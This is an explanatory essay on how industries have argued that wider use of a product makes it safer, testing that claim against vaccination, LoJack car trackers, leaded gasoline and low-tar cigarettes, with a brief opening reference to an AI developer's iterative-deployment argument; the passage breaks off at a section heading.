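# How industries have presented wider product use as a safety measure, and how to test such claims

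## The claim that wider use makes a product safer

Companies that sell risky products, such as fuels, cigarettes, chemicals and nuclear power, have often argued that a product becomes safer as more people use it, or that the industry's own rules keep it safe enough without outside limits. Developers of artificial intelligence now argue this too. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in its 2025 statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, "In the continuous world view, deployment aids rather than opposes safety." The "continuous world view" is the belief that AI improves in a series of steps, so developers can learn from today's system how to make the next one safe.

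The claim holds only if public release reveals faults that earlier testing would have missed, the developer repairs them, and the repairs still work on the next, more capable system. The release must also do less harm than the repairs prevent. OpenAI conceded part of the difficulty on the same page, where it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Only some products can meet all of these conditions, so the claim needs evidence about the particular product and release.

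### Two claims and four mechanisms

An *adoption claim* is the claim that wider use of a product will itself reduce harm. A *self-governance claim* is the claim that an industry's own rules keep its product safe enough without outside limits. Companies often make the two together. OpenAI listed its voluntary commitments near the end of the same statement, and wrote that they encourage good practice "even before new laws are in place". (That is a weak form of the self-governance claim, since the company also said that it proposes rules to policymakers.)

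Evidence that wider use makes a product safer does not show that its maker can govern itself. A vaccine may protect a town better as more residents take it, but the manufacturer could still need a regulator.

An adoption claim also needs a mechanism by which more use reduces harm. For example, wider use may reveal faults. Suppose a fault affects one user in 10,000. A trial of 1,000 people has about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one case, while use by 30,000 people has about a 95 percent chance. This is a good reason to let people use the product, but not necessarily to release it as widely as possible. Among 30 million users, the fault would affect about 3,000, when three cases might have been enough to notice it. Finding rarer faults does take more users, and someone has to spot the cases and trace them to the product.

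Another possibility is that the product replaces something worse, which is the usual argument for self-driving cars. Or users may protect non-users, as a vaccinated child does by not infecting a grandparent. Claims about self-governance usually rely on firms policing one another. An explosion at one chemical plant damages the reputation of every chemical company, so each has a reason to press the others to operate safely. The industry's Responsible Care programme put this idea into practice.

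### Harm per use and total harm

The *harm rate* of a product is the harm per unit of use, such as injuries per million miles. *Total harm* is what the harm rate adds up to:

total harm = amount of use × harm rate

Suppose people drive a new kind of vehicle 100 million miles a year, with 4 injuries per million miles, or 400 injuries a year. The maker then improves the design, which halves the rate to 2 per million miles, but use grows fivefold to 500 million miles a year. The vehicle now causes 1,000 injuries a year, 2.5 times as many as before, even though the maker can truthfully advertise it as twice as safe per mile. With fivefold growth in use, total injuries fall only if the injury rate drops by more than 80 percent.

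Whether the growth was bad depends on the *comparison case*, meaning what would have happened without the product, the rule or the wider release. The 400 million extra miles caused 800 injuries. If people would otherwise have covered all those miles in ordinary cars, at 6 injuries per million miles, they would have suffered 2,400 injuries, so the new vehicle prevented 1,600. If they would otherwise have stayed at home, all 800 injuries are additional. The extra use reduces harm only if more than a third of it replaces driving in ordinary cars, and a seller who reports only the harm rate leaves out that share.

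Two further problems affect the counting. *External harm* is harm to people other than the maker and the user, such as a pedestrian hit by a vehicle. A harm rate that covers only drivers and passengers misses it, and so does any total based on that rate. *Self-selection* is the bias that arises when people who choose a product already differ from those who do not. In Scotland, for instance, women vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer, also go to cervical screening more often than unvaccinated women (Palmer, Kavanagh and colleagues, 2025, *Sustained impact of bivalent HPV immunisation on CIN incidence*). A plain comparison of the two groups therefore mixes the effects of the vaccine and the screening.

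### Vaccination

None of this rules out a true adoption claim. Vaccination is the best-known example, and the theory behind it is precise enough to predict how much use is needed. Epidemiologists write R0 for the number of people whom a typical infectious person infects when everybody else is still susceptible. If R0 is 4, one case leads to 4 new cases and those lead to 16. Now let a share p of the population be immune, and let people mix at random. Each case then meets on average only R0 × (1 − p) people whom it can infect. The outbreak shrinks when that number is below 1, which happens when

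p > 1 − 1/R0

The herd immunity threshold is the share of people who must be immune for each case to produce exactly one more. For R0 = 4, it is 75 percent, because three of every four contacts must be immune. Any further immunity makes the disease decline, which benefits unvaccinated people as well as everyone else.

The simple formula assumes random mixing and a perfect vaccine. *Herd Immunity* (Fine, Eames and Heymann, 2011) describes what happens without those assumptions. If a vaccine cuts transmission by only a share E, the coverage a population needs rises to (1 − 1/R0)/E. With R0 = 4 and E = 0.9 that is 83 percent, and with E below 0.75 even vaccinating everybody would not eliminate the disease. Parents who refuse vaccines tend to know one another, so their children can form a cluster where an outbreak takes hold even if national coverage looks high enough. Most important for adoption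 claims in general, a vaccine that prevents illness in the recipient but does not reduce infection or infectiousness does nothing for non-users, so wider use protects them only if there is a mechanism by which it does so.

Partial vaccination coverage can even cause harm. Rubella is mild in most people but dangerous to the foetus in early pregnancy. When vaccination makes the virus rarer without eliminating it, some unvaccinated girls escape infection in childhood and catch it as adults. Fine and colleagues report at least one instance where this increased the number of babies born with congenital rubella syndrome.

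The benefit to non-users can be large. In 2000 the United States licensed a vaccine for young children against seven strains of pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several state health departments tracked serious infections through every clinical laboratory in areas with about 16 million people. CDC's *Direct and Indirect Effects of Routine Vaccination of Children* compared 2003 with 1998–1999, projected the result to the whole country, and estimated that cases from the seven strains had fallen by 29,599. It calculated that the vaccine had directly prevented 9,140 of these by multiplying the earlier number of cases in children under five by the share of children with three doses (68.1 percent) and by the vaccine's efficacy in a large trial (93.9 percent). It attributed the remaining 20,459, or 69 percent,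 to reduced transmission.

Attributing a remainder to one cause is risky, because it also includes the effects of anything else that changed over those years. CDC answered this concern well by pointing out that a general trend should have affected all strains, whereas only the strains in the vaccine declined. Other strains became more common and caused 4,721 additional cases, which reduced the net number of cases prevented to 24,878. The agency called its split between direct and indirect effects crude, but its estimate of the indirect share would have to be far too high for non-users to have had no benefit.

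The Scottish data give more direct evidence, because Palmer and colleagues could compare unvaccinated women with other unvaccinated women. Among those born in 1988–1990, before the programme, doctors found moderate or severe precancerous changes of the cervix at a rate of 668 per 100,000 women per year. The rate was 169 among unvaccinated women born in 1995–1996, whose classmates had mostly had the vaccine at 12 or 13. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk at equal lengths of follow-up, was 0.28, and 0.14 for severe changes alone. The later group was small, with 3,956 women and 33 cases. Self-selection could also bias the comparison here too, because almost nobody born in 1988 could have the vaccine, while those born in 1996 who went without it were an unusual minority. But poorer women were less likely to have the vaccine and more likely to develop the disease, so that particular bias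 should have made the protection look smaller than it was.

### Hidden car trackers

The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found an effect similar to that of vaccines in a consumer product unrelated to infection, in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998). LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. They recovered 95 percent of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with roughly 60 percent of stolen cars overall, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research.

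A visible steering wheel lock may just send the thief to another car. LoJack has no sticker, so thieves cannot tell which cars have it and take a risk with any car they steal. Ayres and Levitt asked whether this reduced theft for all car owners, including those who had not bought LoJack.

Researchers could test this claim because LoJack needed the cooperation of local police and so entered one market at a time. It entered Massachusetts in 1986, South Florida in 1988 and three more markets in 1990, and was in 12 markets by the end of 1994. Cities that did not yet have it could serve as the comparison group. *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides, describes the data, which covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, including their economic conditions, policing and age structure.

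Cities with LoJack averaged 1.8 car thefts a year per 100 residents, compared with 1.2 across all the cities, so a simple comparison would have suggested that the device encouraged theft. The economist Steven Landsburg explained in a 1997 magazine column, *Property Is Theft*, that people buy more security equipment where theft is high, and that regulators also behave differently there. Ayres and Levitt had to correct for this self-selection before they could estimate how LoJack sales affected theft.

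After the correction, they found that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented about one car theft a year. Thefts fell less in the rest of the state. Owners and their insurers received less than 10 percent of the total benefit, and almost all the rest went to other people in the area. In high-crime areas, the social benefit of an additional LoJack was about fifteen times its cost. Landsburg put this at roughly $1,500 a year in prevented losses for $100 a year in expense. NBER also mentions that car theft in Boston fell by 50 percent after LoJack arrived, but that figure is much weaker evidence because it also reflects everything else that changed in Boston over those years.

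Only about 2 percent of cars in an area had LoJack five years after it was introduced there, but a few devices can have a large effect because professional thieves deliver cars to "chop shops", which take them apart for resale. One transmitter can lead the police to the whole operation. The *Lojack* slides give an example in which 3 percent of cars carry the device. A shop that handles 50 stolen cars a year then has a 78 percent chance of receiving at least one equipped car (1 − 0.97^50), and a shop that handles 100 has a 95 percent chance. In Los Angeles alone, LoJack led to the break-up of 53 chop shops.

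Thieves might of course have turned to other crimes. Ayres and Levitt checked, and rates of other crime did not change appreciably.

Ayres himself later also questioned the study's assumption that LoJack leaves the risk to the owner's own car unchanged, so that any fall in theft counts as a benefit to others. In *Freakonomics of Car Theft* (2007), he described a night with the New Haven police, who followed a LoJack signal to a car that its owner had arranged to have "stolen" for the insurance money. If LoJack discourages that kind of fraud, some of the decline came from fewer thefts of the buyers' own cars, though probably not much. If there was one car for every two residents, 1.8 thefts per 100 residents equals 3.6 per 100 cars. A hundred LoJacks prevented about 33 thefts, so even if theft of the equipped cars had stopped completely, that would account for only about a tenth of the effect,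 unless the buyers' cars were at far higher risk than average.

The same device had a different effect on outsiders in Mexico, where Ford installed it in certain new models in four states and its distributors advertised the fact, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 and found that the theft risk for protected cars dropped by 48 percent, or about 119 thefts a year. In states without LoJack, however, thieves took about 22 more cars a year of the same models. Total theft still fell, but people without the device were worse off because others had it. The claim that wider use of LoJack also protects people without it was true in American cities such as Boston, but would have misled car owners in the Mexican states that didn't have it.

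In both vaccination and car tracking, people other than the seller measured the benefit to non-users. Public health agencies counted infections and precancers, and academic economists estimated thefts. LoJack and Ford staff in Mexico helped Gonzalez-Navarro obtain data, but the theft reports came from the insurers' association. A seller's own records would hardly have been enough, because they cover customers and the effect was on everyone else. LoJack's makers did not advertise this effect, and said that they sold recovery, not deterrence. Early cost-effectiveness estimates for the pneumococcal vaccine also left out the protection of unvaccinated people, and CDC concluded that this made them undervalue the vaccine.

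## Leaded gasoline: ordinary use as the test of safety

The makers of leaded gasoline sold it because it allowed more powerful and efficient engines, not as a safety product. When doctors objected that lead is a poison, the makers replied that ordinary use had shown no harm and that the industry would watch for any. In citing ordinary use, the makers were treating it as a safety test, as AI developers now do in *iterative deployment* (releasing successive systems to the public and using what they learn to make later ones safer). The promise to watch for harm was a self-governance claim. Americans burned leaded gasoline for fifty years before the federal government first limited it on health grounds.

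Lead was added to gasoline to stop engine knock. An engine gets more work out of its fuel if the piston compresses the mixture of gasoline and air more tightly before the spark, but with the ordinary gasoline of the early 1920s, tight compression made the mixture burn far too fast. Drivers heard this as a knocking sound, and it could damage the engine. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley and other researchers at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped knock at a concentration of about one part in 1,300. A penny's worth treated a gallon, according to Kovarik's *Ethyl* (2005). Sales began in February 1923. The next year General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to market the additive, which the chemical company DuPont manufactured.

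### The advice of 1922

In October 1922, before leaded gasoline went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the U.S. Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to stay in the lower air of busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces the official response through letters. An assistant surgeon general wanted the Service to run experiments. The director of its chemistry and pharmacology division objected that these might take a year and would be of little practical use, because a trial under ordinary conditions "should show whether there is a risk to man". The director advised the Service to rely on the industry for data.

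The idea had some basis, because animal experiments only partly predict effects on people. But ordinary use is a trial only if somebody examines the users and compares them with similar people who do not use the product. The director's advice left that work to the companies that wanted to sell leaded gasoline, and they had not begun. When the Surgeon General asked about the health effects, Midgley replied that the companies had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data. He still predicted that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

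General Motors then paid the U.S. Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust from leaded fuel. Rosner and Markowitz show that the contract became stricter as the work went on. In September 1923 the Bureau was fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the company could comment on every manuscript, and two months later Ethyl obtained the right to approve them. The Bureau also agreed to keep its progress out of the newspapers, and its officials left the word "lead" out of their own letters in case one leaked. Because Ethyl could have kept an unfavourable result from the public, a favourable one was weaker evidence than it looked, even if the Bureau's measurements were right.

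In late October 1924, workers who made the concentrated compound at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey developed tremors and hallucinations. Rosner and Markowitz count 5 deaths and 35 severe poisonings among 49 workers, while Kovarik gives 7 deaths and 33 men hospitalized. Men had already died at plants in Ohio and elsewhere in New Jersey. The day after the fifth death at Bayway, the Bureau published its preliminary findings and called the danger to the public from lead in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, and other public health scientists objected that the Bureau had kept the cages in its animal tests well ventilated, so lead dust could not build up. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned the fuel.

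The deaths were weak evidence about the risk to motorists, because the victims had handled the concentrate. Midgley told reporters this, and added that the diluted fuel had been on sale for more than a year at over 10,000 filling stations without a report of ill effects. This was the simplest form of the argument from ordinary use, and it was reliable only if ill effects would have been reported.

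### The conference of May 1925

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925. Two weeks later the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, brought company officials, doctors and labour representatives together in Washington. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the meeting verbatim. Cumming explained that no federal law would let the Service control shipments of tetraethyl lead even if it proved harmful. States and cities could ban the fuel, but a national halt depended on the company.

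Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". He said three cubic centimetres of it might make a gallon of gasoline go 50 percent further, at a time when the government was looking for every way to conserve oil. He thought it would be a blunder to give it up because some animals had died in experiments, and wanted the decision to rest on "not fears but facts". Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physiologist who supervised the health of Ethyl's workers, promised that the company would stop selling leaded gasoline at once if anyone showed an actual hazard, but said it would not give up such an important material because of opinions.

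Kehoe's rule would let sales continue until somebody proved harm, but his opponents wanted evidence of safety first. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that adding lead to all of the country's gasoline would release about 50,000 tons of lead a year, and said the makers must first prove it harmless. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an expert on exhaust gases, agreed with Hamilton that nobody should extend the use of the fuel without full information. After Howard's speech, Henderson replied that the industry could hardly complain of being rushed. He said it had written to him about an investigation in March 1922, and that he and others had offered to carry one out if they could do so freely, but the company had dropped the matter. He thought it should stop selling the fuel until the investigation was done. E. W. Webb, who also spoke for Ethyl, answered that the company had gone to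 the Bureau of Mines and Columbia University instead.

Henderson also estimated how much lead a person would inhale on the street. He calculated that the exhaust of a car on leaded fuel would contain about 1.4 milligrams of lead for each litre of carbon monoxide. The air in New York's busy streets contained about one part of carbon monoxide in 10,000, so a man who breathed 4,000 to 5,000 litres of it in ten hours would inhale roughly half a milligram of lead. According to one authority, a milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson's estimate was high because he assumed that all the cars burned leaded fuel and that no lead stayed in the muffler, but it showed that lead in street air was worth measuring.

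Howard claimed a "100 per cent record" for the fuel in ordinary use. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department supported this with reports from the state's cities. In Cincinnati, for example, inspectors had visited every filling station and found no employee who knew of a case of illness. Rosner and Markowitz later discovered that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, which was not public knowledge at the time.

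But even an honest survey of this kind would have missed most lead poisoning. Henderson doubted that one good doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case. He had seen doctors in Danbury, Connecticut, fail to diagnose mercury poisoning in hat makers whose hands shook too badly to lift a glass of water. Midgley gave the best evidence of the problem when he told the conference that his own plant had at first watched its men for the usual signs of lead poisoning, which appeared only after the men were seriously ill. If the makers could miss the early symptoms in workers they were watching, filling station attendants were unlikely to notice them in themselves.

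The conference then had to decide how to get better evidence. Francis Patterson, who headed industrial hygiene for the state of Pennsylvania, argued that the fuel had to be on sale, since otherwise investigators would have nobody to examine. Henderson and Haven Emerson of Columbia disagreed, saying that some garages could be supplied for the experiment while all other sales stayed suspended. Their plan would have allowed a trial under ordinary conditions while exposing far fewer people. The delegates avoided a vote on whether to demand a halt. They praised Ethyl's voluntary suspension and asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven experts to carry out a study, paid for entirely from public funds, and report by 1 January if possible.

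### The study of 1926

The committee had about seven months. It made use of Dayton and Cincinnati, where sales had started early and some drivers still had leaded fuel. James Leake, a Public Health Service surgeon, led a team that examined 252 men (U.S. Public Health Service, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, 1926). They included 77 drivers and 57 garage workers and fuel handlers who had used leaded gasoline for a median of about two years. For comparison, Leake chose 36 drivers and 21 garage workers who used ordinary gasoline. The other 61 men came from two factories with a known lead hazard and were included to check that the tests could detect lead poisoning.

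The study was careful for its time. One doctor took each man's work history and gave him a random number, so the other examiners did not know which fuel he used. They looked for symptoms, measured lead in the faeces, and counted "stippled" red blood cells, which contain small granules and can be a sign of lead absorption.

About 12 percent of drivers had definite stippling whether or not they used leaded fuel, and the two groups had practically identical amounts of lead in their faeces. The garage workers who handled leaded fuel had absorbed somewhat more lead than those who did not, and those with the heaviest exposure excreted the most. Still, only 15 percent of them exceeded 0.3 milligrams of lead per gram of ash, compared with over 80 percent of the factory workers. From the clinical examination alone, the team identified 14 cases of lead poisoning in the factories and none that it attributed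 to leaded gasoline.

The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that states regulated its distribution and use. But it acknowledged that it had studied few men and that two years was a short time for lead's effects to appear, so even the slight storage of lead in garage workers might eventually lead to poisoning or chronic disease. It also warned that if leaded fuel became widespread, "conditions may arise very different from those studied by us". That was a real possibility, because leaded fuel had never made up more than 5 percent of gasoline sales in either city. The committee wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse", and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

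### What no cases among 134 men can rule out

There is a simple way to see how much the absence of cases proves. Suppose that each man who used leaded fuel had a probability p of developing recognisable lead poisoning during the study period. The chance that none of n men would do so is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with no cases, set that chance to 5 percent:

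(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. If a study finds no cases among n people, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n.

The 1926 study included 134 men who used leaded fuel (77 + 57), so the upper bound is 3/134, or about 2.2 percent. The study's results are therefore consistent with one man in 45 developing lead poisoning within two years. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation, told the 1925 conference that about 767,000 Americans worked as drivers, garage hands or filling station attendants. A rate of 2.2 percent would mean about 17,000 poisonings among them.

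Even the upper bound of 2.2 percent depends on the examiners having classified everyone correctly. One garage worker, who filled 50 to 70 tanks a night, had narrowed vision, drowsiness, twitching arms and pins and needles. A hose had splashed leaded gasoline over his face twelve days earlier, but he said some of the symptoms had begun months before that. The U.S. Public Health Service found no evidence that lead was the cause. If lead was the cause, the study had one case and the upper bound rises to about 3.5 percent. The bound also applies to all users only if the 134 men were typical of them. The team examined men who were still at work, so it would have missed anyone who had become ill and left, although it did ask local doctors and labour leaders about injuries and found none.

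None of this arithmetic applies to slow harm. If a product poisons one user in five, but never in less than ten years, a two-year study will find no cases whether it includes 134 people or 134 million. The rule of three will give a tiny upper bound for the larger study, but that bound will hold only for the first two years. Counting cases also misses a small loss spread over a whole population. If lead lowers a child's IQ from 103 to 100, no doctor will diagnose a disease. The 1926 study could not have found any effect on children, because all of its subjects were adult men.

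In a speech in April 1925, Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes the speech from the *New York Times*.

### Who carried on the investigation

Kehoe and his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati continued the research and published their next large study in 1928. In *A Study of the Health Hazards*, Kehoe, Thamann and colleagues (1928) explained that the industry, not the public, should pay for further work because the committee had found no immediate danger. The Public Health Service provided some outside supervision: it helped plan the study, observed it and received the original data. But Ethyl paid for the research, and Kehoe, who ran it, was the company's medical director.

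The study included 164 men who worked with leaded gasoline, 35 of them garage mechanics, and Kehoe had followed some of the mechanics for more than four years. But it had no new group of mechanics who had not worked with the fuel. Only about two years after sales resumed, leaded gasoline had spread so far that Kehoe's team found it "practically impossible" to be sure that any garage worker had avoided it, so they reused measurements from 1926. Widespread use was supposed to reveal the risk, but it was also removing the comparison group, at least for the workers with the heaviest exposure. A trial with a limited supply, as Henderson and Emerson proposed, would have preserved that group.

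Over the following decades Kehoe developed a theory, which Kovarik summarises, that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body can get rid of it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold. Kehoe had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead, sometimes for years, and this work led to diagnostic limits of 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. A doctor would notice symptoms at those levels. To treat them as the level at which harm begins, Kehoe had to assume that lead does nothing important that a doctor cannot see.

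In 1959 the industry wanted to raise the limit on tetraethyl lead from 3 to 4 millilitres per gallon, and the Surgeon General asked another committee for advice. The committee accepted the increase because it knew of no evidence that three decades of use had harmed the public. But it also regretted that the Public Health Service had never carried out the studies recommended in 1926, which left the committee without the blood measurements it needed. The committee used the lack of known harm to justify more lead, even though almost nobody outside the industry had looked for harm.

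### How the claim was overturned

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, made the first serious challenge. While using lead in meteorites to estimate the age of the Earth, he found that lead from the air, the water and his own hair was contaminating his samples. He built a much cleaner laboratory and discovered that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level of lead. In a 1965 article, he wrote that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead, and that people suffered "severe chronic lead insult".

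This undermined the comparison Kehoe had relied on since 1925. At the Washington conference, he had reported lead in the excreta of men from Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded gasoline. Other experts suspected a laboratory error. Kehoe was probably right about the measurement, since the U.S. Public Health Service also found small amounts in ten of its own laboratory workers. But he assumed that because this lead was common, it was natural and therefore safe. People already absorbed lead from sources such as paint, pipes and food, so men who had never used leaded gasoline could not show what a body without industrial lead was like.

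Kehoe reviewed Patterson's article before publication and recommended that the journal print it so that others could demolish it. In 1966 both men testified before a Senate committee, where Kehoe said that his research had settled the matter and Patterson attacked health agencies for working so closely with industry. Kovarik reports that Patterson lost research funding. Later work on Arctic ice and ocean sediments confirmed that lead levels had risen greatly since the industrial revolution.

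Patterson had shown that exposure was abnormal, but not that it was harmful. Evidence of harm at low doses came from studies of children. In 1979 the paediatrician Herbert Needleman and colleagues compared schoolchildren with high and low levels of lead in their baby teeth. None had symptoms of lead poisoning, but those with more lead scored about four points lower on an IQ test after the researchers adjusted for family background. Families in lead-contaminated homes differ in many ways from other families, so one such comparison could not establish that lead was the cause. Later studies that followed children from birth also linked low levels of lead to lower IQ.

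Meanwhile the government had begun to remove lead from gasoline. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first health-based limit in December 1973. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule, stressed in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009) how much it owed to scientists independent of the industry. New cars also began to need unleaded fuel.

Withdrawing leaded gasoline tested its safety in a way that introducing it had not. Between 1976 and 1980, lead in American gasoline fell by about half. The federal health survey found that average blood lead fell by 37 percent over the same years, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre. Other sources of lead, such as food cans, were also declining, so gasoline may not explain the whole drop. But the same pattern appeared in other countries, and *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline for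 controlling other environmental pollutants*, a study of New Zealand, concludes that removing leaded gasoline was probably the major factor in the fall in blood lead.

The size of the drop is also hard to reconcile with Kehoe's account. He had estimated that people took in about a third of a milligram of lead a day from food and drink and only a twentieth of a milligram from the air, which would make air about 13 percent of the total. The lungs absorb lead more efficiently than the gut, which explains some of the difference. Lead from exhaust also settled on soil, crops and household dust, so it reached people in ways that air measurements would miss.

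All of these averages were far below Kehoe's threshold, so by his standard the typical American had never been at risk. But in 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben used past blood lead levels and the measured relationship between lead and IQ to estimate that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. The estimate is approximate because it includes lead from all sources, not just gasoline, and depends on the relationship assumed at each dose. A loss of 2.6 points can't be detected in any one child. Even with good IQ tests, researchers would need about 520 exposed and 520 unexposed children for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

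In addition to lost IQ, the systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (2022) attributes to leaded gasoline both disordered behaviour in children and premature deaths from heart and kidney disease in adults.

### The defence, and the alternatives

The makers had a better case in 1925 than this outcome suggests. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors and president of Ethyl, told the conference that cars used only about 5 percent of the energy in their gasoline at ordinary driving loads. He said that higher compression could raise efficiency by at least half, and that Americans were about to burn 12 billion gallons a year. Many people expected oil to run out within decades. The Navy had also used leaded fuel on long flights and reported no ill effects. Some of these benefits were real, although Rosner and Markowitz link the additive to General Motors'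 plan to sell larger and faster cars, which would offset part of any fuel savings.

The science of the time was also limited. Aub said his laboratory had needed several months to learn how to recover all the lead from bone, and the experts disagreed about whether healthy people had any lead in their excreta. Nobody in 1925 could have measured a loss of two or three IQ points from traffic fumes. The committee did good work in the time it had, and Ethyl had stopped selling before anyone forced it to.

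The industry also learned from acute harm. After workers died, it stopped sending concentrated fluid to filling stations, put automatic machinery in the Dayton plant and redesigned the DuPont plant. Those cases had obvious victims, a known workplace and a short delay between exposure and illness, so the companies could find the cause and see whether the fix worked. Slow damage to the public had none of these features, so the companies' success in the factories was no reason to expect that they would prevent it.

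The limits of measurement did not justify unlimited sales either. Hamilton, Henderson and David Edsall, a Harvard dean with long experience of lead poisoning, had all explained that lead could build up without clear symptoms. If nobody could detect slow harm, the absence of reported harm was not evidence that none was occurring.

Tetraethyl lead was not the only way to prevent knock, although Midgley called it "the only material available" for the purpose in April 1925. His claim would have been the strongest part of the defence if it were true, but he must have known it was false. In a 1922 paper he had described alcohol and benzene as known remedies. Standard Oil already sold a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington, and a few months after the conference Howard privately rated such blends "equal or superior" to leaded fuel, according to Kovarik.

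Kovarik accuses the company's men of telling the conference that no alternatives existed, but Kettering acknowledged in his speech that alcohols and benzene-like compounds prevented knock. He objected that they could not do so for the great volume of ordinary gasoline. This was a serious practical objection, because an alcohol blend needed 10 to 20 percent alcohol, and 10 percent of the country's gasoline in 1925 would have been 1.2 billion gallons. Leaded fuel needed less than 0.1 percent additive. However, alcohol would have replaced some of the gasoline, and Ford reported that it cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make.

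Benzene was not safe either, since it causes leukaemia. But the country did not have to choose one additive for all its fuel in 1926. Oil companies were also improving their refining methods, which would produce gasoline that knocked less even without an additive. Charles-Edward Winslow of Yale, a member of the 1926 committee, wanted chemists to keep looking for an additive with a less poisonous metal or no metal, but nobody acted on his recommendation.

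## Replacing a more dangerous product: cigarettes and self-driving cars

A company whose product replaces something more dangerous can admit that it does some harm and still claim that wider use saves lives, whereas the makers of leaded gasoline had to argue that their product did no harm. Tobacco companies implied that filter and low-tar cigarettes saved lives in this way, but these turned out to be about as deadly as the cigarettes they replaced. Better evidence supports the same claim for e-cigarettes and some self-driving cars.

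### How many new users cancel the benefit

A replacement product changes total harm in two ways:

change in harm = switchers × (new rate − old rate) + extra users × new rate

Switchers are people who would otherwise have used the old product, while extra users would have used neither. Suppose the old product kills 5 of every 1,000 users a year and the new one kills 1. If a million people switch, 4,000 fewer die each year. But if the new product also attracts four million extra users, 4,000 of them die each year, which cancels the benefit. In general, the benefit disappears when the number of extra users per switcher reaches the old death rate divided by the new one, minus one.

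Sales figures do not show who has switched. A smoker who changes brands looks like a switcher, but if she would otherwise have quit, she is an extra user. Someone who adds the new product to the old one has not switched either. The formula also needs the new rate in actual use, which may differ from the rate in a laboratory.

### Filter and low-tar cigarettes

In the early 1950s researchers linked smoking to lung cancer and found that painting tobacco tar on the backs of mice caused cancer. Many smokers quit, but most could not or did not want to. It was reasonable to expect cigarettes with less tar to cause less cancer, and by the 1960s public health authorities recommended them. Manufacturers added filters, which they advertised as scientific discoveries made of pure modern materials, and later sold brands called "Light" and "Ultra-Light". The machine-measured tar yield of American cigarettes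 fell by more than 60 percent in fifty years. Yet the National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001), often called Monograph 13, found no evidence that these changes had benefited public health.

The problem began with the Federal Trade Commission's test, in which a machine takes a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette has burned down to a set length. Tobacco industry researchers had chosen the puff settings arbitrarily in the 1930s, to compare cigarettes that were then much alike. Smokers puff as they like, and most are trying to get a certain amount of nicotine.

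One of the most important ways manufacturers lowered the machine's readings was to cut small holes in the paper around the filter. If half of each puff is air from the holes, the machine draws 17.5 millilitres of smoke instead of 35 and records roughly half the tar. A smoker can get the rest by taking puffs twice as large or by blocking the holes, which were placed where lips or fingers easily covered them. A longer paper wrap around the filter also made the machine stop sooner, although a person could still smoke the tobacco underneath.

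Several brands that yielded only 0.1 milligrams of nicotine in smoking-machine tests had between 8.7 and 11.2 milligrams in the tobacco of each cigarette. The average for American brands was 10.2 milligrams.

*Behavioural compensation* is a change in how people use a safer-looking product that cancels some or all of its benefit. Smokers of low-yield cigarettes took larger and more frequent puffs, inhaled more deeply or smoked more cigarettes. The ratio of tar to nicotine in smoke is fairly constant, so smokers who took in as much nicotine as before also took in about as much tar. Surveys of ordinary smokers found little or no relationship between a brand's nicotine yield and its smokers' blood levels of cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. The National Cancer Institute concluded that people who switched brands voluntarily appeared to compensate completely.

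Cigarette companies expected smokers to try to preserve their nicotine intake, as a 1961 industry memo shows. A 1975 memo reported that Marlboro and Marlboro Lights delivered the same amounts of tar and nicotine to actual smokers. At a research conference in 1968, an industry scientist distinguished a "health reassurance" cigarette from one that would really cause less disease. Companies did study filters and catalysts that might have removed specific poisons. But they could hardly advertise a less harmful cigarette while denying that their existing ones caused any disease, so they never developed these designs into a product with proven benefits.

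### Why early studies looked favourable

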